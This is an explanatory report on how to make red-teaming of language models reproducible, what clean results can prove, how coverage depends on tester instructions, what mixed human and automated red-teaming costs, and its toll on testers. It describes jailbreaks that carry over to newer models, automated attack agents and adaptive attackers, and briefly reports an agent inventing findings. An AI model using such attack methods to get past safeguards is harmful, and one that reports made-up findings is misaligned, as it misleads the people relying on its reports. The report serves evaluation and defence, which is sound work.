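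Replaying only the successful conversations can also exaggerate how much a new version has improved. Suppose each conversation in a set of human conversations would succeed 30% of the time if replayed. The team keeps only the ones that worked, so their recorded success rate is 100%, but when the software replays them against the unchanged target, about 30% succeed. A team that replayed them only against a new version might mistake this drop for a 70-point improvement. To avoid this, the team has to replay them against the old version as well and compare the two replay rates. It also helps to replay some of the failed conversations, because the new version may be vulnerable to an approach that the old one resisted.

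### Two institutes, one set of tasks

A second team can also keep the tasks and build everything else itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which Singapore's and Korea's institutes used the same tasks but built their own testing pipelines. A model simulated users making innocent requests of the agents, and the institutes checked whether sensitive data went to the wrong place. According to a June report from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the 12 tasks came from areas such as customer support, web automation and office work. They covered five risks, including the agent failing to consider who would see the data, using more data than it needed, and exceeding its access rights.

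If the same failure appears in both pipelines, a bug in one of them probably didn't cause it. The 2024 pilot compared results in a similar way, but on maths problems with exact answers. This time the institutes had to judge long sequences of actions, on which people and judge models can disagree.

Two teams can draw different conclusions even from the same log. *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a TinyFish company newsletter, reports results from 660 runs. The best agent met about 84% of the safety criteria and 85% of the correctness criteria on average, but only 40% of its runs were fully correct and fully safe. The weakest agent had no such runs. One team could truthfully report that the best agent was 84% safe, while another could report that it made a mistake in most of its runs.

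These combined figures don't show how closely the two pipelines agreed. Because the users weren't trying to cause harm, the exercise is closer to a test of whether accidental failures recur under different testing software. It can't show whether different attackers would have reached the same conclusion.

### What to record for each attempt

The bookshop's log entry for novel 17 would need more detail before another team could use it. A fuller record might look like this:

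| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Goal 17, attempt 3 of 5, conversation 83, 14 March at 10:42 UTC |
| Target | Model version and host, system prompt version 6, temperature 0.7, limit of 800 tokens per reply, name filter version 2 |
| Attacker | Seed attack by tester B under brief version 3, reworded by a named model version with stored instructions and settings |
| Software | Name and version of the script, and the complete request as sent, including any text the software added |
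| Conversation | Every message, reply, tool call and error message, in order |
| Interruptions | No filter block, refusal by the attacking model or lost connection |
| Ending | One reply received, stopped as planned after 9 seconds |
| Verdicts | Judge model version 4: pass. Tester C: fail, because the false alibi identifies the gardener. Both used rule version 2. |

The entries on software and interruptions would have exposed the broken Kimi runs and the blocked requests in Lasso's test. For manual attacks, Japan AISI recommends routing traffic through a proxy, a program that captures every message, so the record doesn't depend on the testers' notes.

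Japan AISI also uses the record to repeat an attack after the developer applies a fix. One repetition isn't enough, because an attack that works only occasionally would probably fail on a single attempt even if the fix did nothing.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, released its non-binding *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October 2026. The manual has eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the July public draft in more detail. The draft's reporting phase used attack success rate, recall (the true positive rate), false positive rate and pass@k, which usually corresponds to the best-of-K rate. In the draft, OWASP also told teams to turn successful attacks into tests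 that run again whenever the product changes.

NeuralTrust writes that this scoring lets results hold up across model updates. Consistent scoring can reveal that an update changed the result, but it can't ensure that an old result applies to the new model. None of the four measures shows whether a second team with other attackers would get the same result.

### Publishing attacks without helping attackers

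A record detailed enough for another team to repeat a test also contains working attacks, so Japan AISI warns teams to handle their reports with great care. These attacks can work on later models too. *Security Stress Test*, a May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still worked unchanged.

*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too effective to release. Withholding a tool built to break other models is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers or finding out how much of the gap between them came from unequal access.

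Controlled sharing is a partial solution. A team can publish its threat model, settings, judging rule, software versions and counts, and give the attack texts only to the developer, a government institute or researchers who agree to keep them secure. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so reviewers can later confirm that they received the same attacks the team used. The institutes in the 2024 pilot found their parsing error by exchanging code and logs directly, and could not have found it from the accuracy figures alone.

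If only selected reviewers receive the red-teaming material, everyone else has to trust them, and a developer may prefer reviewers who are unlikely to object. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

A second team can check a conclusion without the original attacks by using the published threat model, recruiting its own testers and writing new attacks. Keeping the original attack texts secret therefore mainly prevents checks on outputs and rates. The second team still needs access to the same version of the target, which only the developer can provide if the model is internal or retired.

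## What can be concluded when little or nothing is found

Suppose the bookshop repairs every leak it has found, then attacks the new version of its assistant 300 times and gets no leaks. This doesn't show that the assistant is safe. If a second team got the same result, that would show only that the result is repeatable.

### From a clean result to a safe model

Written out in full, the argument for safety has four premises:

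1. The attacks covered the harms that matter and were at least as good as those the assistant will face in use.
2. The attacks reached the target, and the judge would have recognised a failure.
3. The team found few failures or none.
4. Customers will use the same system that the team tested.

The conclusion is that the assistant fails rarely enough to be safe.

If the system is updated after the test, customers may be using a different system from the one tested. A lenient judge can miss failures, and a software fault that cuts attacks short can hide them, as happened with Kimi in Lasso's experiment. A team can check for all of these problems. It is much harder to check whether the attacks covered what matters, because an attack that nobody thought of does not appear in the log.

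When testers find little, their effort alone doesn't show that there is little to find, because effort helps only if it goes into the right attacks. Effort is also difficult to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, estimates the hours outside testers spent by counting the blocks of time in which they were active. The researchers chose the block length to match the hours testers reported in a survey, and they warn that testers may have overstated those hours.

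One confirmed leak proves that the assistant can leak, but refusals can't rule leaks out, however many there are, because nobody can try every input and an input that failed today may work tomorrow. A clean result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious weakness remains. If the team had a 90% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. If the team had only a 20% chance, it falls only to about 44%.

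A team can estimate its chance of finding a weakness by planting known ones in a copy of the target and counting how many the testers find. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Briand and colleagues studied software inspections this way, putting 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. But planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, and a team can plant only the kinds it has already thought of.

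### What zero failures in 300 attempts rules out

If every attempt has the same independent probability *p* of causing a failure, *n* attempts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the assistant passes all 300 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, *p*, is about 1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 1%, the assistant would pass all 300 attempts less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the assistant is 95% likely to be safe.

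A rate of 1% may also be far too high. In a million similar conversations, it would produce 10,000 leaks. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A poor judge weakens the upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, 300 clean verdicts are compatible with a true rate of 2%. Repetitive inputs weaken the bound more. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 seed attacks in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a seed succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent attempts and the bound rises to about 9.5%. This problem is common in mixed red-teaming, where software can turn a few human seeds into thousands of inputs.

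*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an impossibility theorem for very rare harms. Once a team has fixed its scoring rule, its safety threshold and the largest number of trials it can run, no clean result is informative evidence of safety below some failure rate, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge that also counts borderline replies will measure a higher rate, which may be high enough to test. If it isn't, the paper recommends relying on evidence other than benchmarks, since larger benchmarks won't help. The theorem assumes roughly independent trials and leaves open what adaptive attacks could achieve.

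### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal any ending. A random sample of 300 wordings would almost certainly miss it, and the team would be right to put the leak rate for random wordings below 1%. But a customer who reads each refusal and adjusts the next request might find that wording and post it online, where it would work for everybody who copied it. Contestants in Gray Swan's contest broke Claude Opus 4.5, although it resisted 99.5% of attempts.

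A clean result from adaptive attackers is better evidence about adaptive attacks, but it is harder to turn into a bound because the attempts depend on one another and the result depends on the attackers' skill. Talokar and colleagues use survival analysis. If none of the allowed strategies achieves a goal, they record no success within the budget rather than treating the result as proof of safety, much as a medical trial records that a patient was still alive when the trial ended. If the share of goals achieved is still rising at the limit, the attacker would probably achieve more with a larger budget. If it has levelled off, this attacker may have no useful strategies left, but another might.

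Attackers can also exploit the end of testing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a banking task in which an assessor issued a statistical certificate after nine trials, and 11 violations followed in the remaining 31 trials. This was a single run, so the exact rate means little. But the problem is general because the rule for ending inspection also determines how long an adversary can operate uninspected.

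### Estimating what remains from the overlap

When people and software work separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. Suppose people find 40 distinct failures and software finds 60, with 12 on both lists. The software found 12 of the people's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures that exist, its 60 findings imply a total of 200. With n₁ and n₂ findings, of which *m* are shared, the estimate is

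N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

If one search finds 40 failures and another finds 60, with 12 found by both, the team knows of 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 failures. The estimated total is 40 × 60 / 12 = 200, so about 112 remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in the next catch. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to decide whether to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the total is likely to be lower when more of the defects were found by several inspectors rather than only one.

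A common correction for small counts, due to Chapman, is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The estimated total is about 191 findings, with a 95% interval from roughly 117 to 265. Even if all the assumptions hold, anywhere from about 30 to about 180 could therefore remain to be found. The estimate is also sensitive to how reviewers match findings. It would be 150 with 16 matches instead of 12, and 300 with 8.

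The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, people and software both tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 500 failures, 100 easy and 400 hard. People find 30 easy and 10 hard ones, while software finds 40 easy and 20 hard ones. If the two searches are otherwise independent, they would share about 12 easy failures by chance and hardly any hard ones. The two lists again have 40 and 60 entries, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 200, although the true total is 500.

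Shared blind spots lower the estimate further. If nobody tests the assistant in Amharic, leaks in Amharic can't appear on either list, so the estimate will be the same however many there are.

Other errors depend on how the team organised the work. If software uses people's findings as seed attacks, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Having people and software look for different things has the opposite effect. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) notes that bug bounties, penetration tests and a company's own engineers each tend to find different kinds of flaw. The estimate is therefore most useful when people and software have the same brief and pool their findings only at the end.

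Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could count AI agents' actions from incomplete logs, in cases where the true total was known. When Theodoro applied Chapman's formula to two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When the formula was applied to the logs and a different kind of record, the system's final state, the interval contained the true count in 250. In simulations with a related method, the logs lost actions more often if the other record couldn't show them. When the logs lost these actions a tenth more often than others, the intervals contained the true count about 65% of the time, and when they lost them a fifth more often, about 19%. The intervals barely widened, so their width didn't show that they had become less reliable.

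Log entries are easier to count than a language model's failures because actions, unlike failures, can have exact identifiers. But the same formula applies to both, as does Theodoro's advice to check the design rather than the estimate. A person and a model are more likely to have different blind spots than two models from the same family. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which Claude models both wrote and audited a set of specifications. The ninth audit found nothing, but the researchers acknowledge that this showed only internal consistency, because the writer and the auditor could share blind spots.

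The estimate is least reliable when a team has found few failures. If one side finds three failures, the other finds four, and one is common to both, the estimated total is 12. A second match would cut it to 6. With none in common, the simple formula divides by zero. In a small exercise, low overlap is a useful sign that many failures may remain, but high overlap is only weak evidence that few do, because both sides may have found the same easy failures.

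### Coverage depends on the instructions

Coverage is the share of relevant harms, situations and languages that an exercise tested, so calculating it requires a list of what is relevant. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "coverage score" that counts how many of six predefined threat categories the attacks activated. Even a perfect score does not show that threats outside those six categories were tested.

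Planning coverage is still better than leaving it to chance. Suppose customers use the bookshop's assistant equally often in 200 combinations of genre, language and question type. If it always leaks in one combination and never in the others, its overall leak rate is 0.5%, and 300 random attempts would miss the problem about 22% of the time. A team that tried every combination once would be certain to find it if that combination was on its list.

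Instructions tell testers what to look for. In their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 manual and automated exercises and identified thirteen dimensions along which instructions vary:

- the text: how narrow its subject is, its length, and whether it includes examples and definitions of harm
- the testers: their expertise, their role, their incentives, and whether they work at the same time
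- the exercise: the target and how testers reach it, the rules of conduct, the evaluation, the required format, and the limits on time and resources

Human testers had time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks and were paid between $38 and $2,000. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may share almost none of these properties.

To measure the effect of instructions, the researchers took five sets of instructions written for people by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one narrowed it to loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific example.

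The attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. Five open models served as targets. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm described more narrowly | 16.1% |
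| Harm described with a specific example | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, but the averages hide differences between kinds of harm. As the instructions became more specific, success rates fell for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm they were highest with the most specific instructions (22.7%). On the model GLM-5.2, narrowing physical harm to loss of life cut the success rate from 13.9% to about 5%, probably because the model had strong safeguards against the narrower request.

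Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its own knowledge, long ones provide material for a convincing pretext, and medium ones restrict the attacker without helping it much. Examples may give it a pattern to copy, while definitions may point to a boundary and make it refuse. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

The researchers also compared how much the kind of harm and the target affected the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by 1.31. If the success rate were 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters almost as much as the choice of model.

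That conclusion holds only for the five open models. When the researchers added an unnamed proprietary frontier model, the typical effect of changing the target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7, but the four properties of the instructions still had effects in the same directions. All these estimates are rough because they are based on only three kinds of harm and five or six targets.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the table suggests. Only the Anthropic and UK instructions contained examples, and only the Meta and UK ones defined harm, so other features of those texts could explain the differences. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions were not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for other differences between the five source texts. They were significant without that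 control. The evidence on specificity is better because the researchers deliberately varied it within each text.

The main experiment also used one attacker model, one judge and no human testers. The lack of human testers matters most for definitions, because a person might use a definition as a checklist, whereas a model takes it as a reason to refuse.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of a red-teaming exercise determines what it covers, rather than coverage being something testers discover. Their success rates are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure how often attacks worked, not which kinds of failure turned up. A stronger argument is that testers who look only for offensive language won't learn whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. If testers find little in an area that their instructions did cover, the wording of those instructions may be part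 of the reason.

A report of few or no failures needs to include the instructions. If publishing their exact text would help attackers, the researchers suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Who is missing from red teams

Coverage also depends on the knowledge of the people who choose which harms to test. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets for red-teaming. All had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Nineteen studied only single messages, although several thought longer conversations were important.

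The interviews show that gaps pass from one project to another because people who reuse a dataset usually adopt its categories of harm. One participant concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A team building a dataset about stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another participant found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few requests reworded. A participant who had run jailbreaking contests said that one can "never say this is representative", because new attacks keep appearing.

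The sample came from the creators and users of public datasets, and only three participants worked in industry, so it doesn't describe the red teams at large developers, some of which bring in outside specialists. But other teams use these public datasets and may mistake the harms they cover for a complete list.

Time limits can narrow coverage even in a large and varied group. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with little time often returned to the same area because harmful replies were easy to get there. Harder areas could go untested. They recommend recording why each member was included or left out, how expertise is distributed across the team, and its possible blind spots.

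Members of the public usually join red-teaming late. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. It found that participants could test systems that companies had already built but had no direct say in systems still under development. For example, a participant can report that a chatbot gives bad advice about welfare benefits, but only after a company has decided to build it.

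### Reassurance without assurance

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that treating red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They thought public discussion of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Majumdar and colleagues also warned that red-teaming becomes just for show if an organisation has no process for ranking the problems found, fixing them and checking the fixes.

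Defenders of red-teaming reply that it was never meant to provide assurance by itself. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop held to inform British policy before that year's AI Safety Summit. Participants considered red-teaming one tool for identifying and managing risk, useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. They advised governments not to build mandatory risk management around any single method. Majumdar and colleagues agree that no amount of testing before launch can anticipate every problem, and recommend continued monitoring.

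This reply is correct about what red-teaming can do, but it answers the criticism only when the other tools exist and can affect a decision. If a developer launches a model because a red team found nothing, and has no plan for detecting harm afterwards, red-teaming is the only input. For harms too rare to appear in any affordable test, the other tools have to provide most of the evidence.

One way to tell whether a clean result affected the decision to launch is to ask what result would have stopped the launch. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues recommend setting a threshold of acceptable risk before testing starts. If no result would have delayed the launch, the developer can't cite the exercise as a reason for launching, though testing may still have revealed problems worth fixing.

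## What mixed red-teaming costs

A developer that sets a threshold of acceptable risk also has to decide how much testing to pay for. The most useful measure for this is the cost per distinct confirmed finding, which is the total cost of the exercise divided by the number of different failures that someone has verified.

In the bookshop's test, 200 attempts produced 8 leaks. If the test cost $900, mostly in staff time, and the 8 leaks came from 3 separate weaknesses, the shop paid $4.50 per attempt, $112.50 per successful attempt and $300 per finding. If the shop then sent another 2,000 useless rewordings at a cent each, the cost per attempt would fall to about 42 cents, but the cost per finding would rise to about $307.

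In automated work, the cost per successful attack can be far lower than the cost per distinct finding. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which a coding agent keeps rewriting its own attack program. Against four moderately resistant models, it produced 579 successful attacks for $41.07 in model fees, or about 7 cents each. Against two tougher models, it produced 258 for $74.78, or 29 cents each. These counts include duplicates, and two techniques accounted for 97% of the 258. If each technique counts as one finding, the two cost about $37 each. The cost per finding is much lower if a technique counts again for every kind of harm it enables, so a team has to set its rule for duplicates before it quotes a price.

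The total cost must also include runs that found nothing. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tested models as attackers on a set of challenges, successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, while failed runs cost between $0.096 and $133.35. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give an example from ordinary software security. Anthropic reported that the run in which its Mythos model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. But that was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed.

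### Where the money goes

| Component | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Threat model, written brief, scripts, access to the target | New kinds of target |
| Expert hours | Choosing harms, writing seed attacks, holding conversations | Kinds of harm, number of human conversations |
| Translation | Translating prompts and correcting the translations | Prompts × languages |
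| Model calls | Fees or computing for the attacker and the target | Prompts × languages × models × repeats |
| Judging | Judge models, human review, labelled samples to check the judge | Prompts × languages × models × repeats |
| Sorting | Merging duplicates and ranking severity | Number of flagged replies |
| Care for testers | Training, breaks, counselling | Hours spent with disturbing material |

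The largest expense depends on the method. In AutoRISE, three judge models evaluated every reply, and this judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the fees. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes an automated search that ran most of its models on rented graphics processors. One five-day run cost roughly $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for the processors. Neither figure includes the time people spent building the systems.

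Human checking can easily cost as much as the models. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, it submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't publish the cost, so Pesoli and colleagues estimated it from assumed figures. If the models cost $5,000 to $20,000, that would be $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. If a specialist earned $100 to $250 an hour and spent between half an hour and two hours on each report, checking would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. A harmful reply usually takes less time to check than a browser vulnerability, so these amounts don't carry over to red-teaming a model, but there too software can produce reports faster than people can read them.

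### When automation pays for itself

Let *F* be the cost of setting up the automation, *m* the cost per finding when people do the work by hand, and *a* the cost per finding with automation. Finding N failures costs N × m by hand and F + N × a with automation. The two are equal when

N = F / (m − a)

In an illustrative case, automation costs $12,000 to set up, and a finding made by hand costs $400. Each reply that the software flags costs $5 in model fees and $20 for a person to check it and compare it with earlier findings. If every flagged reply were a new, real failure, *a* would be $25 and automation would pay for itself after 32 findings.

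In practice some flags are false alarms and some are repeats. If *c* is the cost per flag, *r* the share of flags that are real failures, and *u* the share of those that are new, then

a = c / (r × u)

| Flags that are real | Real failures that are new | Automated cost per finding | Findings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $25 | 32 |
| 50% | 100% | $50 | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | $200 | 60 |
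| 50% | 12.5% | $400 | Never |

False alarms alone hardly matter, because $50 is still far below $400. But false alarms and duplicates together can eliminate the saving, even though the software is just as fast. The manual cost needs the same adjustments, since people also report false alarms and duplicate one another's findings.

The target may also have fewer failures than the set-up needs to find to break even. If the break-even point is 60 distinct failures and testers can find only 40, the set-up won't recover its cost in a single test. It might still do so if the team can reuse it on later versions, though someone will have to maintain it.

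The formula treats *a* as constant, but it usually rises as the easy failures run out. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts and 49 with a limit of 2,000. Fees and computing averaged about $12.50 per vulnerability. If spending rose in proportion to the number of prompts, the two extra vulnerabilities cost about $290 each.

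In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI agents attacked a practice network built to be vulnerable. With the same supporting software, Claude Opus 4.6 made 27 confirmed findings for $72.30 and the newer Opus 4.8 made 31 for $112.40. The four additional findings cost about $10 each, compared with averages of $2.68 for Opus 4.6 and $3.63 for Opus 4.8. Without the supporting software, money went to findings that Opus 4.8 had made up, and its cost per confirmed finding rose to $8.26.

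A team deciding whether to keep running automated agents should look at the cost of the latest few findings, not the average since the start. Once those findings cost more than a person's would, the remaining budget is better spent on people, provided they can still find something new.

### Adding languages, models and repeats

The number of replies is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of languages, models and repeats. Sending 600 prompts in each of ten languages to two models produces 12,000 replies, roughly the scale of the governments' joint exercise in ten languages. Reading them at two minutes each takes 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person. Sending every prompt five times would raise that to 2,000 hours, about a year's work.

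Adding a third model would produce 6,000 more replies and take 200 more hours of reading, but no translation. Adding an eleventh language would produce only 1,200 more replies and take 40 more hours of reading, but someone would have to translate 600 prompts and check the translations. Either addition would also require new labelled samples to check the judge model.

Fees are a poor guide to the cost of mixed red-teaming because they leave out people's time. Gautam and colleagues estimate that testing one more model with their finished attacks costs $1 to $3. They reduced each of their two runs to 200 prompts, and reading 200 replies by hand would take nearly seven hours.

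Auditing a random tenth of the 12,000 replies would take 40 hours instead of 400. If 10% of the replies are failures, the audit would estimate the overall failure rate to within about 1.6 percentage points.

The loss of precision is much greater for individual languages. Each combination of model and language would have only about 60 audited replies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Two languages would have to differ by around 10 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The audit is therefore good value for a team that wants one overall rate, but a poor choice for comparing languages.

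### Published prices and claimed savings

The prize money for contests is public, but it is only part of the cost. The 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues used had $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, an average of less than $40 each. The top seven shared $14,600, and each challenge had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, so most participants worked for nothing or almost nothing. The organisers also had to run the platform and pay or persuade people to judge appeals when the automatic scoring failed.

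In October 2026 Gray Swan launched a red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Gray Swan sells access to such people, so it gains if customers think they are scarce. The sponsors gain publicity and new attacks, but they could have spent the money on automated attacks, so the prize pool is some evidence that they consider human attacks worth paying for.

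Commercial assessments cost from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a test of the whole system, according to Forrester's post *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*. Forrester urges readers not to economise, then promotes its own report and advice on choosing a supplier. The wide price range also benefits security companies, because it makes almost any quotation look normal. The post doesn't state how many findings a customer can expect, so the prices can't be converted into a cost per finding.

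Dreadnode claims that its agent cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. Its demonstration took about three hours, and Dheekonda and colleagues write that even comprehensive assessments take the company days instead of weeks. The estimate of weeks comes from Dreadnode's own experience, not a timed comparison, and the company benefits if customers believe it. The three hours can't include much checking, because reading the 573 "findings" at two minutes each would take 19 hours. Automation isn't always faster even for the attacks themselves. Successful users of Dreadnode's Crucible site reportedly took less time by hand than with scripts, although the published times conflict.

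The automated search that found 47 vulnerabilities reportedly saved 3.9 hours of human labour on each one, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. The search also found 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities as three human experts did with the same number of queries (47 against 12), so the hours may be that ratio reused by mistake. The cost of $12.50 per vulnerability covers only fees and computing, not the work of the experts who confirmed and scored the results. Researchers, like companies, have an interest in making their own methods look cheap.

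The study of the practice network compares its $112.40 run with an estimated cost of $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior human tester. The estimate assumes 8 to 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, and the study did not time anyone. It calls the comparison illustrative and notes that people also supply judgement and advice on repairs.

Better reporting would make such claims easy to check. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that reports on AI searches for software flaws give the number of candidate flaws before and after removing duplicates, the number accepted, the hours spent checking, the cost of failed runs and the work of building the system. A red team could publish all of this without revealing its attacks.

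### What the work does to testers

Some of the burden falls on the testers. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda or encourage self-harm, a person may have to play a racist or an abuser for hours, then read and document the model's responses. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this interactional labour. They argue that it differs from content moderation because red-teamers help create the harmful material they review.

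Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Pendse and colleagues' evidence on red-teamers comes mainly from interviews and press accounts, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. They also cite evidence from related situations, such as a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, however, felt positive about the work. The risk probably depends on the subject matter, the length of exposure and the person.

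Pendse and colleagues consider protection the employer's duty, as with any other workplace hazard, which is simplest when there is an employer. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that the work also goes to outside experts, crowdworkers, overseas contractors and volunteers, more than 2,000 of whom took part in one event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. Some experts receive access to models or a line on their CV instead of money. Labour protections become harder to enforce as the work passes between more parties, and a low cost per finding may simply reflect costs shifted to someone else.

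A budget can include testers' breaks, training and support from the start. If these take up a fifth of paid time, every hour of review costs 25% more, and the 400 hours of reading require 500 paid hours.

Automation can protect people from some harmful material. If software can reliably recognise the worst images, there is little reason to make anyone look at thousands of them. But automation can also concentrate the exposure. Someone who attacks a model by hand sees mostly refusals, with perhaps 3 harmful replies among the 60 they read in an hour. Someone who checks 30 flagged replies an hour, of which 60% are real failures, sees 18 harmful ones.

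In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should support testers' skill and judgement instead of replacing them. They draw on the history of content moderation, where companies introduced automation partly to cut costs. Moderators came under pressure to work faster, often without more support, and many left. The software also flagged harmless posts, which gave moderators more to review.

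For red-teaming, Zhang and colleagues suggest software that generates variations of an expert's prompts, training material that becomes more severe in stages, and filters that make realistic images less disturbing but still recognisable. Testers would still make the decisions that need knowledge of a community or subject. The proposals are sensible, but Zhang and colleagues justify them by analogy with moderation and don't test whether teams organised this way find more failures or stay healthier.

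Looking after testers can also save money. If capable people are becoming scarce, as Fredrikson says, replacing a tester who burns out is expensive, and the new one will take time to become as good. The cost per finding in a single exercise won't reflect this, because a team can lower it by giving reviewers more flagged replies per hour. A team that tracks the cost per finding should therefore also record how many hours each person spends with disturbing material and how many testers leave.
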